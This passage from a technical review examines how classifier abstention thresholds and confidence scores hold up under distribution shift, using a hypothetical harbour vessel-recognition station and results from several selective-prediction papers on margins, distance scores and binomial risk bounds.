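If the system answers nothing in an environment, it can't miss the target there, and the researchers count its risk as zero when averaging. Excluding those environments raises this run's average selective risk from 8.2 to 10.5 percent for the smaller model and from 5.3 to 7.9 percent for the larger. The effect is more extreme at a stricter target of 5 percent, where the full SHIFT-JEV procedure never missed the target with either model but refused every question put to the smaller one and nearly all of those put to the larger.

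The threshold failed for both models on the exam questions. Accuracy fell sharply, to about 46 percent for the smaller model and 71 percent for the larger, and both answered less often than on familiar tasks. This combines the lower coverage of Case A with the higher selective risk of Case C. Refusing roughly halved the error rate for both models, but the old threshold still let through too many mistakes, about a tenth of the smaller model's wrong labels and more than a third of the larger model's. The paper describes mistakes on these questions as confident, so the result also partly fits Case B.

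The banking and financial sets are extreme examples of Case A, though the refusals had a different cause in each of the two models. The smaller model labelled only 19 percent of the banking requests and 38 percent of the financial posts correctly. Its risk-coverage curves show that even the 5 percent of decisions in which it was most confident were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time. The system refused every input, so these are the error rates it would have had with a looser threshold. No threshold would have let it answer a useful share of these inputs at the target risk, so refusing all of them was the right response.

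Refusing every request lost more correct answers with the larger model. It would have labelled 56 percent of the banking requests and about 60 percent of the financial posts correctly. In the third set, half the requests lay outside the listed intents and "none of the above" was a permitted answer. The larger model would have been right on 86 percent of that set. All three sets have at least 16 options, and the number of options is an input to the learned score, so the score may rate questions with many options as risky. That would prevent errors by the smaller model but also block answers from the larger model that are mostly correct.

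In the two sets where the researchers changed only how often each news topic occurred, coverage was higher than on the familiar mixture and the classifier still met its target. But news stories are easier than the average familiar question, so these results are poor evidence about class-mix shift at a station where the more common classes are harder.

### Questions with no right answer

SHIFT-JEV also tested familiar questions with the correct option removed. Every answer is then wrong, so selective risk is 100 percent at any threshold that lets an answer through, as it is when every vessel in a stream is from outside the station's classes. With the learned score, the smaller model refused 35.8 percent of these questions, while the larger model refused only 17.2 percent and so gave wrong answers to about five in six.

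The refusal rate was almost useless as a warning. In one run, the smaller model refused 38.7 percent of questions whose options the researchers had only reordered, and 32.8 percent of questions with no correct option. An operator would have seen slightly fewer refusals while the error rate among the answers rose from about 10 percent to 100 percent. With a fuller version of the procedure, which added another signal to the score, the larger model refused 41 percent of the impossible questions on average. The three runs gave 72, 14 and 38 percent, so the average is a poor guide to what any one trained system would do.

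Image classifiers can also accept images from classes they don't know. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) tested this with photographs of aircraft and birds from unknown classes that looked like known ones. A rule based on the highest class probability accepted 388 of the unknown aircraft and 281 of the unknown birds with high confidence. The paper's method, which also checks whether the evidence supports the proposed class, would have refused 375 of those aircraft and 189 of those birds. These counts don't give a refusal rate, but the bird results show that a second check may leave about a third of such mistakes in place.

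### How strongly the refusal rate responds

Another common rule is to refuse when an estimate's error bars are too wide, but their width may increase only slightly when conditions get harder. Rubi and Katz (2026), in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, studied regression, where a model predicts a number, such as a price or a child's bone age from an X-ray. Their models give an interval around each estimate, which can be used for this width rule. Their alternative is a learned gate, an extra network output trained to pick out inputs the network is likely to handle badly.

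Rubi and Katz set each rule's threshold to accept 70 percent of inputs and left it unchanged. In each of 18 tabular datasets, they found the input variable that most closely tracked the model's errors and treated the fifth of test inputs with the highest values of that variable as a shifted population. On that fifth, the abstention rate rose by a median of 19.3 percentage points with the gate and 4.6 with the width rule. The gate's rate changed more on 15 of the 18 datasets. On diamond prices, retail purchases and taxi journeys, the gate abstained on between 73 and 96 percent of the shifted inputs, while the width rule's abstention rate moved by less than 30 points and sometimes fell.

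These reactions are desirable where errors are more common, but an operating point also includes the error rate among released predictions, and a rule can refuse many more inputs and still release the worst predictions. The shift is also rather artificial. Rubi and Katz used the errors themselves to choose the shifted inputs from the original test set, and they acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than a corruption introduced from outside. On two of the tables, the chosen fifth was easier than the rest, and both rules refused less there.

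They also tried an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as a warning. Across the 15 tables where they could compare every method, the ensemble's abstention rate rose by a median of 13.1 or 16.5 points, depending on how they measured disagreement. This was a larger rise than the width rule's but smaller than the gate's. According to Ortiz's summary of a large 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles stayed calibrated under shift, whereas adjusting a network's confidence after training wasn't enough to keep it calibrated.

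The X-ray data showed an unplanned change in coverage. Rubi and Katz trained a separate model for each of ten target coverage levels and set each model's threshold on validation images.

| Target coverage | Coverage on the test X-rays |
|---|---|
| 95% | 86.5% |
| 90% | 68.0% |
| 80% | 50.5% |
| 70% | 22.5% |
| 50% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 0% |

They attribute the gap to the size of the test set, which has only 200 images, but this can't be the whole explanation. If the threshold accepted 90 percent of such X-rays, the share accepted in a random sample of 200 would usually fall within about four points of 90, and the observed share was 22 points lower. All ten models also missed in the same direction. A real difference between the validation and test images would explain this better, as would gates that fitted the validation images too closely. As background for the first possibility, *ShiftGuard*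 (2026), a paper on risk control in image classification, cites evidence that accuracy can change on a new test set even when its makers nominally followed the original procedure.

The average error at 68 percent coverage was 14.5 months, compared with 20.7 months for a model of the same general design that never abstained. The accepted predictions were reasonably good, so the main problem was coverage, as in Case A. On a larger collection of face photographs, with about 34,000 images in each test set, actual coverage stayed within one percentage point of the target.

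### Photographs, tissue slides and radar

Rabanser tested selective classifiers under two changes that resemble a station's problems with weather and equipment. One experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs, artificially corrupted at five levels of severity. The other used tissue images for detecting cancer, with test images from a different hospital system than the training images. He writes that the classifiers became overconfident in their mistakes as the shift grew stronger.

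The results are accuracy-coverage curves, which don't show where the old threshold falls on them. A hospital with a worse curve could have many more referrals or more errors in the cases the classifier doesn't refer. Ortiz's check on image compression has the same limitation. He resaved the video frames at a much lower quality, and selective risk at 70 percent coverage rose from 9.4 to 10.8 percent. Because the comparison holds coverage fixed, it can't show whether the original threshold would have made the classifier abstain more often.

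Radar researchers have long studied refusal using MSTAR, a public collection of synthetic aperture radar images of military vehicles. A moving sensor makes each image by combining many echoes. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the usual tests. Under the standard operating condition, the network trains on images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and is tested on images taken at 15 degrees, a very small change. Extended operating conditions include steeper angles of 30 or 45 degrees, other versions of the same vehicles, and added noise.

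MSTAR also contains "confuser" vehicles, which belong to none of the classes in training and so test new-class shift. An older paper, *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016), uses them to test a system that computes one score per known class and rejects an image if every score is below a threshold. The results are receiver operating characteristic curves, which plot the share of known vehicles accepted against the share of confusers accepted as the threshold moves. The harbour station would need to know where a threshold chosen beforehand would fall on such a curve, which the curve doesn't show. It would also need to know how often the system mislabels the known vehicles it accepts, but the curve counts all of those vehicles as successes, even if their labels are wrong.

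More recent radar results show how much accuracy can fall when the place or viewing angle changes. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection of radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. A modern image network labelled 96.8 percent of images correctly in the terrain where it had trained and 22.8 percent in new terrain. In a separate experiment with a smaller, fixed amount of training data, accuracy depended mainly on how far the viewing angle was from the nearest one in training.

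The network in these experiments labels every image, so the results include its accuracy $a$ but no coverage or selective risk. The accuracy still limits what any threshold can achieve, because selective risk at coverage $c$ is at least $1-a/c$. If at most 5 percent of a station's answers may be wrong, its coverage can be at most $a/0.95$, and it reaches that only with a score that ranks nearly every correct label above every wrong one.

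| Condition | Accuracy with no refusals | Highest possible coverage at 5% selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Training terrain | 96.8% | 100% |
| New terrain | 22.8% | 24% |
| 15° from nearest training angle | 57% | 60% |
| 30° from nearest training angle | 39% | 41% |
| 45° from nearest training angle | 26% | 27% |

If confidence falls enough, the station sends at least three-quarters of its images from new terrain to the operator. Otherwise, its errors go through without the operator's review. A drop in accuracy this large makes Case B or Case C far worse than in the invented examples, where accuracy never went below 60 percent.

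Shaya also found reason to doubt that a network with high accuracy on MSTAR would abstain sensibly elsewhere. When he blanked out the middle of every image and left only a thin frame of background, the network still identified 73.3 percent of the vehicles, compared with 10 percent for guessing, so the background itself indicated which vehicle was in the image. On ATRNet-STAR, background cues helped in familiar terrain, but hiding the background in new terrain raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 percent. A network that relies on the field around a vehicle might stay confident about an unknown vehicle in a familiar field, or become confident for the wrong reasons in a new one. A confuser test that keeps the background the same would reveal only the first problem.

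Adding training images from a new angle for only some classes can lower accuracy on the others. When no class had training images within 45 degrees of the test angle, the network labelled 22.4 percent of images correctly. When most classes had images at the test angle and a few didn't, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0 percent, and the network assigned most of their images to the classes it had seen from that angle. This could happen at the harbour station after a camera is moved. If the station collects new pictures of ferries and cargo ships but none of fishing boats, the network may start labelling fishing boats as ferries. Whether the threshold catches those errors depends on the network's confidence in them, which accuracy figures don't measure.

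## Whether the confidence score still ranks errors last

A badly calibrated confidence score can still work perfectly for abstention, because calibration depends on the scores' values, while the risk-coverage curve depends only on how they rank the inputs. When new conditions change that ranking, the curve can move.

Suppose the station's classifier gives five images, A to E, scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.40. It labels A, B and C correctly and D and E wrongly. The average score is 0.74 but only 60 percent of the labels are right, so the classifier is overconfident. Squaring every score lowers the average to 0.59, close to the true accuracy. The order stays the same, so if the station also squares its threshold, the classifier answers the same images as before.

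Suppose glare on the water raises D's score to 0.95 and lowers the scores of A, B and C to 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60. The labels and the set of five score values are unchanged, but a mistake now ranks first.

| Coverage | Selective risk before the glare | Selective risk after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 60% | 0% | 33% |
| 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier answers three images both before and after the glare, so the operator's queue stays the same length, but one of the three answers is now wrong. A stricter threshold raises the error rate. The lowest selective risk the station can now reach is 25 percent, whereas before it could answer three images without a mistake.

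### The gap to a perfect ranking

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot compare a real classifier with an ideal one that has the same accuracy but accepts all its right answers first. If both have accuracy $a$, the ideal one's selective accuracy at coverage $c$ is the smaller of 1 and $a/c$, so the gap is

$$\Delta(c) = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \text{selective accuracy at coverage } c.$$

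They derive an upper limit on the gap that a test will show:

$$\hat\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

The Bayes term covers ambiguity in the inputs. If four radar sweeps fit a ferry and a cargo ship equally well, the best possible classifier still errs half the time. The approximation term covers classifiers too simple to find the most likely label. The statistical term, $C\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, covers chance variation in a test on $n$ inputs. Here $C$ is a constant, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. The miscellaneous term covers incomplete training and distribution shift.

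The ranking term measures the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong inputs. Let $\eta_h(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's label for $x$ is right, $A_c$ the set of inputs it accepts at coverage $c$, and $A_c^*$ the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta_h$. Then

$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = E[\eta_h(X) \mid A_c^*] - E[\eta_h(X) \mid A_c].$$

Ambiguity alone can account for a large gap. Rabanser and Papernot tested the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's language model Gemma 3 on exam questions. The area between its curve and the ideal one was 0.018 on the quarter of questions they rated easiest and 0.316 on the quarter they rated noisiest. Over all the questions, the area was 0.107, compared with 0.082 for the 12-billion-parameter version.

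The breakdown is more useful as a checklist than as a way to divide a measured gap into shares, because the sum is only an upper limit and the terms overlap. Fog, for instance, can make images more ambiguous, cause new mistakes and reorder the scores at once. The approximation term also penalizes some correct labels. For two classes, 0 and 1, the paper's formula compares the chance that the classifier's label is right with the chance that the input belongs to class 1. An input that certainly belongs to class 0 and is correctly labeled 0 therefore adds the maximum of 1.

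The gap widened as the shift grew in Rabanser and Papernot's tests on corrupted photographs (CIFAR-10-C) and tissue slides (Camelyon17). For the photographs, they pooled 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and image compression, at each level of severity. They also tested a simple two-dimensional problem whose points they sheared, rotated or moved. They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs under shift.

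A wider gap suggests a worse ranking, but lower accuracy also widens the gap. Only accuracy changes between the invented baseline and Case C, yet the gap grows from 2.4 to 9.7 percentage points. The chance that a random right answer scores above a random wrong one doesn't depend on how common errors are.

### Margins on the raw outputs

One way to improve the ranking is to stop using softmax probabilities. Before the softmax layer, a network produces a raw output for each class, called a logit. If the logits in descending order are $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and the softmax layer first multiplies them all by a scale $\lambda$, the highest probability is

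$$s_\lambda = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ge 2} e^{-\lambda(z_1 - z_j)}}.$$

Changing the scale of the logits never changes the predicted label. With two classes, it doesn't change how the inputs rank by confidence either, but with three or more it can. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which one image has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and another has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3. At a scale of 1, their highest probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the first image ranks higher. At a scale of one third, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second ranks higher. The order can change because confidence depends on every rival class at a small scale but almost only on the closest one at a large scale.

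Liang and colleagues regard it as a serious weakness that ranking by the highest probability depends on the scale of the logits. They took a problem with four overlapping classes, used the best possible linear classifier and multiplied its logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4. Each scale gave a different risk-coverage curve, although the labels stayed the same. A researcher could therefore make the highest probability look like a better or worse confidence score by rescaling the logits. As the scale grows, the ranking approaches the one given by the difference between the two largest logits.

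They propose using that difference as the score, because a common scale can't change its order. They call it the confidence margin:

$$\text{confidence margin} = z_1 - z_2.$$

The second score, the geometric margin, divides each class's logit by the length of that class's weight vector in the last layer, which gives a signed distance from a plane in the network's feature space. The score is the difference between the two largest signed distances.

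Rabanser and Papernot think rescaling has only a limited effect on the ranking, because two images swap places only at isolated temperatures (the temperature is one divided by the scale). But the images can stay swapped beyond that temperature. In their example, the order reverses at a temperature of about 1.7 and stays reversed at every higher one. Their experiments do suggest that the effect is small for temperatures chosen in the usual way. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged.

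Liang and colleagues' four-class example has a natural choice of scale between the extremes, although they write that there is none. The classes are equally common, normally distributed clouds with a variance of 0.15, so a scale of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, turns the softmax values into the true probabilities, and no score can rank better than those on average. A margin has the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to find the right scale, which may be hard to do for conditions that haven't occurred yet.

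A margin also ignores how many classes score close to the leading one, so it can rank two images equally even when one label is more likely to be right. Suppose two images both have a confidence margin of 1, but the leading class has one close rival in the first image and three equally close rivals in the second. If the softmax probabilities are correct, the first label is right 73 percent of the time and the second 48 percent.

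Liang and colleagues tested the margins on mixtures of familiar and shifted inputs, including one of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and 17,256 photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes. With EVA, a large image network, selective risk for most of the other scores they plotted climbed as coverage approached zero, almost to the error rate with no refusals. The answers with the very highest confidence were therefore among the least reliable, and a very strict threshold would have produced a higher selective risk than a looser one. This did not happen with either margin or with a score based on distance to the nearest training images. In the four-class problem, the geometric margin still did best after small random displacements of the points, but it lost its advantage at high coverage when the displacements were four times as large.

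Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, also worked with logits and left the classifier itself unchanged. They compared confidence scores on 84 ImageNet classifiers, some of which had curves much worse than their accuracy would suggest. Their main repair was

$$s(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\lVert z \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert z \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |z_k|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

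which divides the largest logit by a measure of the overall size of that input's logits. This removes differences in size between one image and the next, whereas a margin is unaffected only by a scale that all images share. The repair brought the faulty classifiers into line with the others, and Cattelan and Silva found that the benefit persisted under distribution shift.

### Distances to right and wrong examples

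Logits aren't the only evidence about whether a label is right. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, add the distance between a new input and training examples that the classifier got right or wrong. Their starting point is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the 1930s about choosing between two hypotheses. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and $p_w(x)$ the density of those it labels wrongly. For any given rate of needless refusals, the lemma shows that the station lets through the fewest wrong labels if it ranks images by

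$$\frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)} = \frac{\eta_h(x)}{1-\eta_h(x)} \times \frac{1-a}{a}.$$

The second factor is the same for every image, so this puts the images in the same order as the true chance of being right. The ratio can't be computed exactly, and Heng and Soh estimate it in two ways. In one, they find the $k$ nearest correctly labelled training examples, at distances $u_1, \dots, u_k$, and the $k$ nearest wrongly labelled ones, at distances $v_1, \dots, v_k$. The score is

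$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log v_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log u_i,$$

which is high when the correct examples are closer. The other score works the same way but uses distances to the average of each class, adjusted for how the features vary together. They then add a multiple of the confidence margin, chosen so that neither part overwhelms the other.

The proofs that these scores are optimal need strong assumptions, such as normally distributed features or an unlimited number of examples. Shift also creates a mismatch, because the lemma refers to right and wrong answers in the new population, while the scores use distances to right and wrong answers in the training data. If an image of a ferry in fog lies close to training images that the classifier got right, its score will be high even if the fog makes the classifier get it wrong.

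Heng and Soh tested the scores on CLIP, a network that matches images with written descriptions, on a version of EVA, and on a language model that rates Amazon reviews. Each image test mixed the original ImageNet photographs with one variant of ImageNet, such as sketches or corrupted photographs. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve as a percentage, which is the selective risk averaged over all coverages.

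| Confidence score | CLIP, seven image sets | EVA, four image sets | Reviews, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 8.43 | 5.43 | 13.9 |
| Confidence margin | 5.67 | 4.11 | 14.1 |
| Distance to class averages | 11.3 | 5.60 | 22.2 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 9.83 | 5.56 | 21.3 |
| Right-versus-wrong distance, class averages | 6.50 | 4.18 | 14.4 |
| Right-versus-wrong distance, neighbours | 5.89 | 4.31 | 14.2 |
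| Class-average difference plus margin | 5.12 | 3.86 | 13.9 |
| Neighbour difference plus margin | 5.01 | 4.00 | 13.8 |

The first two columns cover different image sets, so they don't show how much better EVA is than CLIP. On the four sets the columns share, CLIP's best area is 6.43.

On the image sets, the margin did much better than the highest probability, and adding distances helped further, but by less. On reviews, the margin did slightly worse than the highest probability. The best combination there used the highest probability instead of the margin, and it reduced the area only from 13.9 to 13.6.

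Much of the improvement came from repairing a score that already ranked errors badly without any shift. Replacing CLIP's highest probability with the margin cut the area from 9.08 to 4.83 on the original ImageNet photographs alone, and from 15.1 to 12.6 when corrupted photographs were mixed in.

The distance scores also need labelled examples. With 0.1 percent of the labelled ImageNet images, or about one per class, the neighbour combination had an area of 4.81 on the original photographs, close to the margin's 4.83. The area fell to 4.58 with 1 percent of the images and to 3.98 with all of them. A station with few labelled images could use the margin alone and lose little.

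### A second model that predicts errors

A more flexible approach is to train a separate model to predict the classifier's mistakes. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, did this for a language model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The test questions came partly from the familiar collection and partly from an unfamiliar one. They trained the error predictor on the model's right and wrong answers to questions from the familiar collection and from a third collection that was not in the test. At 80 percent accuracy, the system could answer 56.1 percent of the questions when the error predictor decided which to skip, and 48.2 percent when the model's highest probability was used instead. The harbour station could try this with labelled images from another port, in the hope that the classifier makes similar mistakes there.

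Rabanser and Papernot instead use an error predictor as a diagnostic. They trained a small network to predict a classifier's mistakes from its internal features, then checked whether these predictions had a lower squared error than the classifier's own confidence, measured as its highest class probability. The small network improved little on this confidence score on CIFAR-10, but it improved more on CIFAR-100 and most on a collection of car photographs. The improvement was consistently small only when the classifier was an ensemble of five networks.

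They treat such an advantage as evidence of a poor ranking, but it can also come from poor calibration. In the five-image example, squaring the scores halves the squared error without changing the order. But in their tests, the second network also had an advantage over temperature-scaled scores, which suggests poor calibration wasn't the whole explanation.

*SHIFT-JEV* found less benefit from error predictors. Its learned score also came from a model trained on familiar tasks and two known shifts, but within each new environment the score ranked errors only about as well as the highest probability did. The results may differ because the tests combine their data differently. Kamath and colleagues rank familiar and unfamiliar questions together, so an error predictor can improve the ranking just by moving the unfamiliar questions down as a group. *SHIFT-JEV* computes a curve for each environment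 and averages the results, which rules out that kind of gain. The image tests by Liang and colleagues and by Heng and Soh also mix original and shifted images, so part of the improvement they report may come from separating the two.

### Why distance helps in one test and fails in another

*SHIFT-JEV* also tested drift distance, which measures how far a question's text lies from its nearest neighbours among familiar questions, and found it a very poor predictor of errors. A risk model that used only this distance gave a randomly chosen right answer a lower risk than a randomly chosen wrong one with probability 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger, where chance would give 0.50. The areas under the curves were 0.348 and 0.199. A random ranking would give areas equal to the models' average error rates with no refusals, which were 0.358 and 0.199.

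Adding the drift distance to the full risk score didn't help either. The area worsened from 0.2265 to 0.2332 for the smaller model and barely changed for the larger one, from 0.0948 to 0.0959. The addition affected the threshold more than the ranking. At a target risk of 10 percent, the smaller model's coverage averaged 27.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 24 points across three training runs. Over three target levels, both models' thresholds missed their targets more often with the distance added than without it.

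The researchers attribute this to the risk model having learned from two known shifts that the classifier is likely to get distant inputs wrong. That held for the banking requests, which have 77 possible answers, but not for two other sets. The requests that often fell outside the listed intents were unfamiliar but fairly easy, and the exam questions resembled familiar ones, but the classifier made confident mistakes on them.

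On all three of Heng and Soh's models, distance to class averages and distance to nearest neighbours also did worse than the highest probability, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Heng and Soh's improvement came from comparing the distance to right answers with the distance to wrong ones, which *SHIFT-JEV* did not do. An image can be far from all the training data and still lie much closer to the right answers than to the wrong ones.

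The distances also use different features. Heng and Soh measure theirs in one of the last layers of an image network, where an image's position is closely related to its likely class. *SHIFT-JEV* uses only the text of the question, not the answer options, so adding a wrong option nearly identical to the right one makes the question harder without changing its distance. Heng and Soh's image tests keep the same classes from training to deployment, so the regions of right and wrong answers are more likely to carry over than in *SHIFT-JEV*, where the task itself often changes.

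Refusing inputs that are far from the training data can remove most of a classifier's errors in one group and almost none in another. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a classifier that labels people from measurements of their individual cells and refuses to label those whose measurements differ too much from the training data. In one group, measured with a different panel of markers, this rule kept about 60 percent of the correct labels and 20 percent of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would reduce the error rate from 21 percent to about 8 percent and leave roughly half of the group unlabelled. In another group, measured at a different time, the classifier was wrong on 16 percent of people, and the rule kept more than 95 percent of both the correct and the wrong labels.

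At the harbour station, distance would be a useful warning if a new sensor produced strange images that the classifier often got wrong. But it would give no warning about fishing boats fitted with radar reflectors, because their echoes would look like those of familiar cargo ships.

Distance may also be more informative about a batch of inputs than about any single input. *SHIFT-JEV* uses distance to monitor the input stream and to choose among thresholds, though using it to choose thresholds made little difference. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) estimates a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled new data, and including distance improved the estimates on all but one dataset. Such estimates could help a station decide when to investigate, but they wouldn't identify which images to refuse.

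### A better ranking with the old threshold

Even when the area under the risk-coverage curve is smaller, the old threshold can exceed the risk it was set to meet. In the five-image example, suppose a better score puts A, B and C back above D and E, but the glare raises D to 0.84. The ranking is perfect, but D passes the threshold of 0.8, so one of the four accepted answers is wrong.

Similarly, with the smaller model in *SHIFT-JEV*, two scores with nearly equal areas missed the target at very different rates. Liang and colleagues state that their tests measure only a score's potential, and they leave the choice of threshold for future work. Heng and Soh likewise report areas and curves. Kamath and colleagues report the highest coverage possible at 80 percent accuracy on the test questions, so finding the matching threshold requires the labels of those questions.

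*ShadowTransfer* (2026) tests this more directly, with networks that find shadows in overhead images of cities. Each network trains on some cities and then labels the pixels of another. In 59 of 63 combinations, some confidence threshold brought the error rate in the new city down to what it would have been with training data from that city. All four failures were in Phoenix, the most distant of the test cities. So for most of the cities, the ranking was still good enough to be useful. But the old threshold may not be the one that works, and checking whether a particular threshold achieves the target error rate requires labelled pixels from the new city.

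## Thresholds with a guarantee when conditions stay the same

A threshold can look safe on the calibration data partly by luck, even if conditions never change. Suppose the station wants at most 5 percent of its answers to be wrong, and one candidate threshold has a true selective risk of 6 percent. Among 200 accepted calibration images, it would let through 12 errors on average, but about a third of the time it would let through 10 or fewer and seem to meet the target. An engineer who reads a threshold off the risk-coverage curve compares hundreds of candidates and picks the one that answers the most images within the target, which makes it more likely that the chosen threshold met the target only by luck.

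Cieślak and Czyżewski (2026), in *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction*, call this a winner's curse. They constructed a case where errors are equally common at every score, so no acceptance rule is better than any other. They divided the scores into $k$ groups and considered every rule that accepts one half of each group. On $n$ labelled examples, the rule that looks best still seems better than it is by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. A single threshold has much less freedom than these rules, so its bias is smaller but arises in the same way.

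### The exact binomial bound

To work out the margin that a certified threshold needs, suppose a threshold chosen in advance accepts $m$ calibration images, of which the classifier labels $e$ wrongly. If the true selective risk were $b$, the chance of seeing $e$ errors or fewer would be the left side of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{m}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta.$$

The value of $b$ that solves this equation, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is an upper bound on the selective risk with confidence $1-\delta$. If the risk were higher than $b$, the probability of seeing so few errors would be less than $\delta$. The station certifies the threshold if $b$ is no higher than the target.

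With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^m = \delta$, so $b = 1-\delta^{1/m}$. At 90 percent confidence, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the bound is 5.10 percent for 44 accepted images and 4.99 percent for 45. Certifying a 5 percent target therefore takes at least 45 accepted images, and each error raises that number.

| Errors among the accepted images | Fewest accepted images that certify 5% | Observed error rate |
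|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 184 | 2.7% |

If the threshold accepts 200 images, it passes with at most 5 errors, where the bound is about 4.6 percent. With 6 errors, the observed error rate is 3 percent, but the bound is about 5.2 percent, which is too high. These numbers include only accepted images. If the classifier answers 30 percent of a station's images, the station needs about 150 labelled images to get 45 above the threshold.

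A different formula would not help much. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, points out that no other test based on the error count is more powerful at the same confidence, unless it makes its decision partly at random. He tried two other bounds on seven language models with three confidence scores each, and neither gave higher coverage in any of the 21 combinations. Testing more than one threshold does lower coverage, because each extra test is another chance to accept, by luck, a threshold whose error rate is too high.

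### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv proposed an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk, or SGR, that searches for a threshold and allows for the number of tests. It works as follows:

1. Sort the $m$ calibration images by confidence.
2. Use the score of the image in the middle of the current range as a trial threshold.
3. Count the errors among the images with at least that score, and compute the binomial bound with $\delta/\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ in place of $\delta$.
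4. If the bound is below the target, continue in the half with lower scores, where the classifier would answer more. Otherwise, continue in the half with higher scores.
5. After $\lceil\log_2 m\rceil$ trials, return the last threshold and its bound.

With 1,000 calibration images, the search takes ten trials. Each trial uses a bound with 99 percent confidence, so the chance that any of the ten is wrong is at most 10 percent, which gives 90 percent confidence overall. Raising the confidence from 90 to 99 percent per trial doubles the smallest error-free set that can certify a 5 percent target, from 45 images to 90.

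The returned bound can be higher than the target, for example because the last trial failed, so the station has to check it. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound can be far from the target when the score ranks errors badly.

In 2017 they used SGR to set the CIFAR-10 thresholds in the earlier table. For the strictest threshold, they asked for a selective risk of at most 1 percent with 99.9 percent confidence, and the risk on the test images was 0.92 percent at 78.6 percent coverage. The test risk also stayed below the reported bound at every other target they tried on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

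The reported bounds are hard to reconcile with the formula. For the 1 percent target, the classifier accepted about 3,910 of roughly 5,000 calibration pictures and made about 31 errors on them, and the reported bound is 0.99 percent. At 99.9 percent confidence, the binomial formula gives about 1.3 percent for a single threshold and about 1.5 percent after dividing $\delta$ by the 13 trials. A bound of 0.99 percent corresponds to only about 88 percent confidence. The experiment therefore shows that the method gave useful thresholds, but not that their error bounds hold with the stated confidence.

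Another difficulty is that SGR sets each threshold to the score of a calibration image, so a different sample would have led to a different threshold. *When should we trust the annotation?*, which uses SGR, states that the binomial bound holds for a fixed threshold. Balaji handles the difficulty by counting only the images that score strictly above the threshold. Once the threshold's value is known, those images are still independent draws from the population of images that score above it, so the binomial formula applies.

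SGR also counts the image at the threshold. Balaji shows that this is safe if images with exactly that score are at least as likely to be wrong as the accepted images are on average. A sensible score should meet this condition, because the least confident answers should be the most likely to be wrong, but a score that ranks mistakes near the top may not. One image among hundreds will rarely change the result, and Balaji doesn't say that SGR is invalid. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates SGR's guarantee as a theorem.

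The binary search creates a further dependence because the errors counted in one trial determine the next threshold. With 1,000 images, the search could therefore end at almost any of 1,000 thresholds. The published proof sketch applies the bound for a fixed threshold at each step and divides $\delta$ by the ten trials, which leaves a gap in the argument. The practical effect may be small, since neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same images.

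*Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) avoids both problems by listing its thresholds before using the calibration labels and dividing $\delta$ among them. All the bounds then hold simultaneously with the stated confidence, so the user can pick any listed threshold afterwards. However, each bound needs a larger margin. With 20 thresholds, each needs 99.5 percent confidence for 90 percent overall, and a 5 percent target requires at least 104 accepted images without an error.

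### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

The station can test several thresholds without dividing $\delta$ if it decides their order in advance. This is one version of Learn then Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues. For each threshold, the station tries to reject the hypothesis that the selective risk exceeds the target $\alpha$. If the threshold accepts $N$ calibration images with $E$ errors, the station computes the chance of $E$ or fewer errors in $N$ answers if the true risk were exactly $\alpha$. If this chance is at most $\delta$, the station rejects the hypothesis, so the threshold passes and the station tests the next one. The station stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

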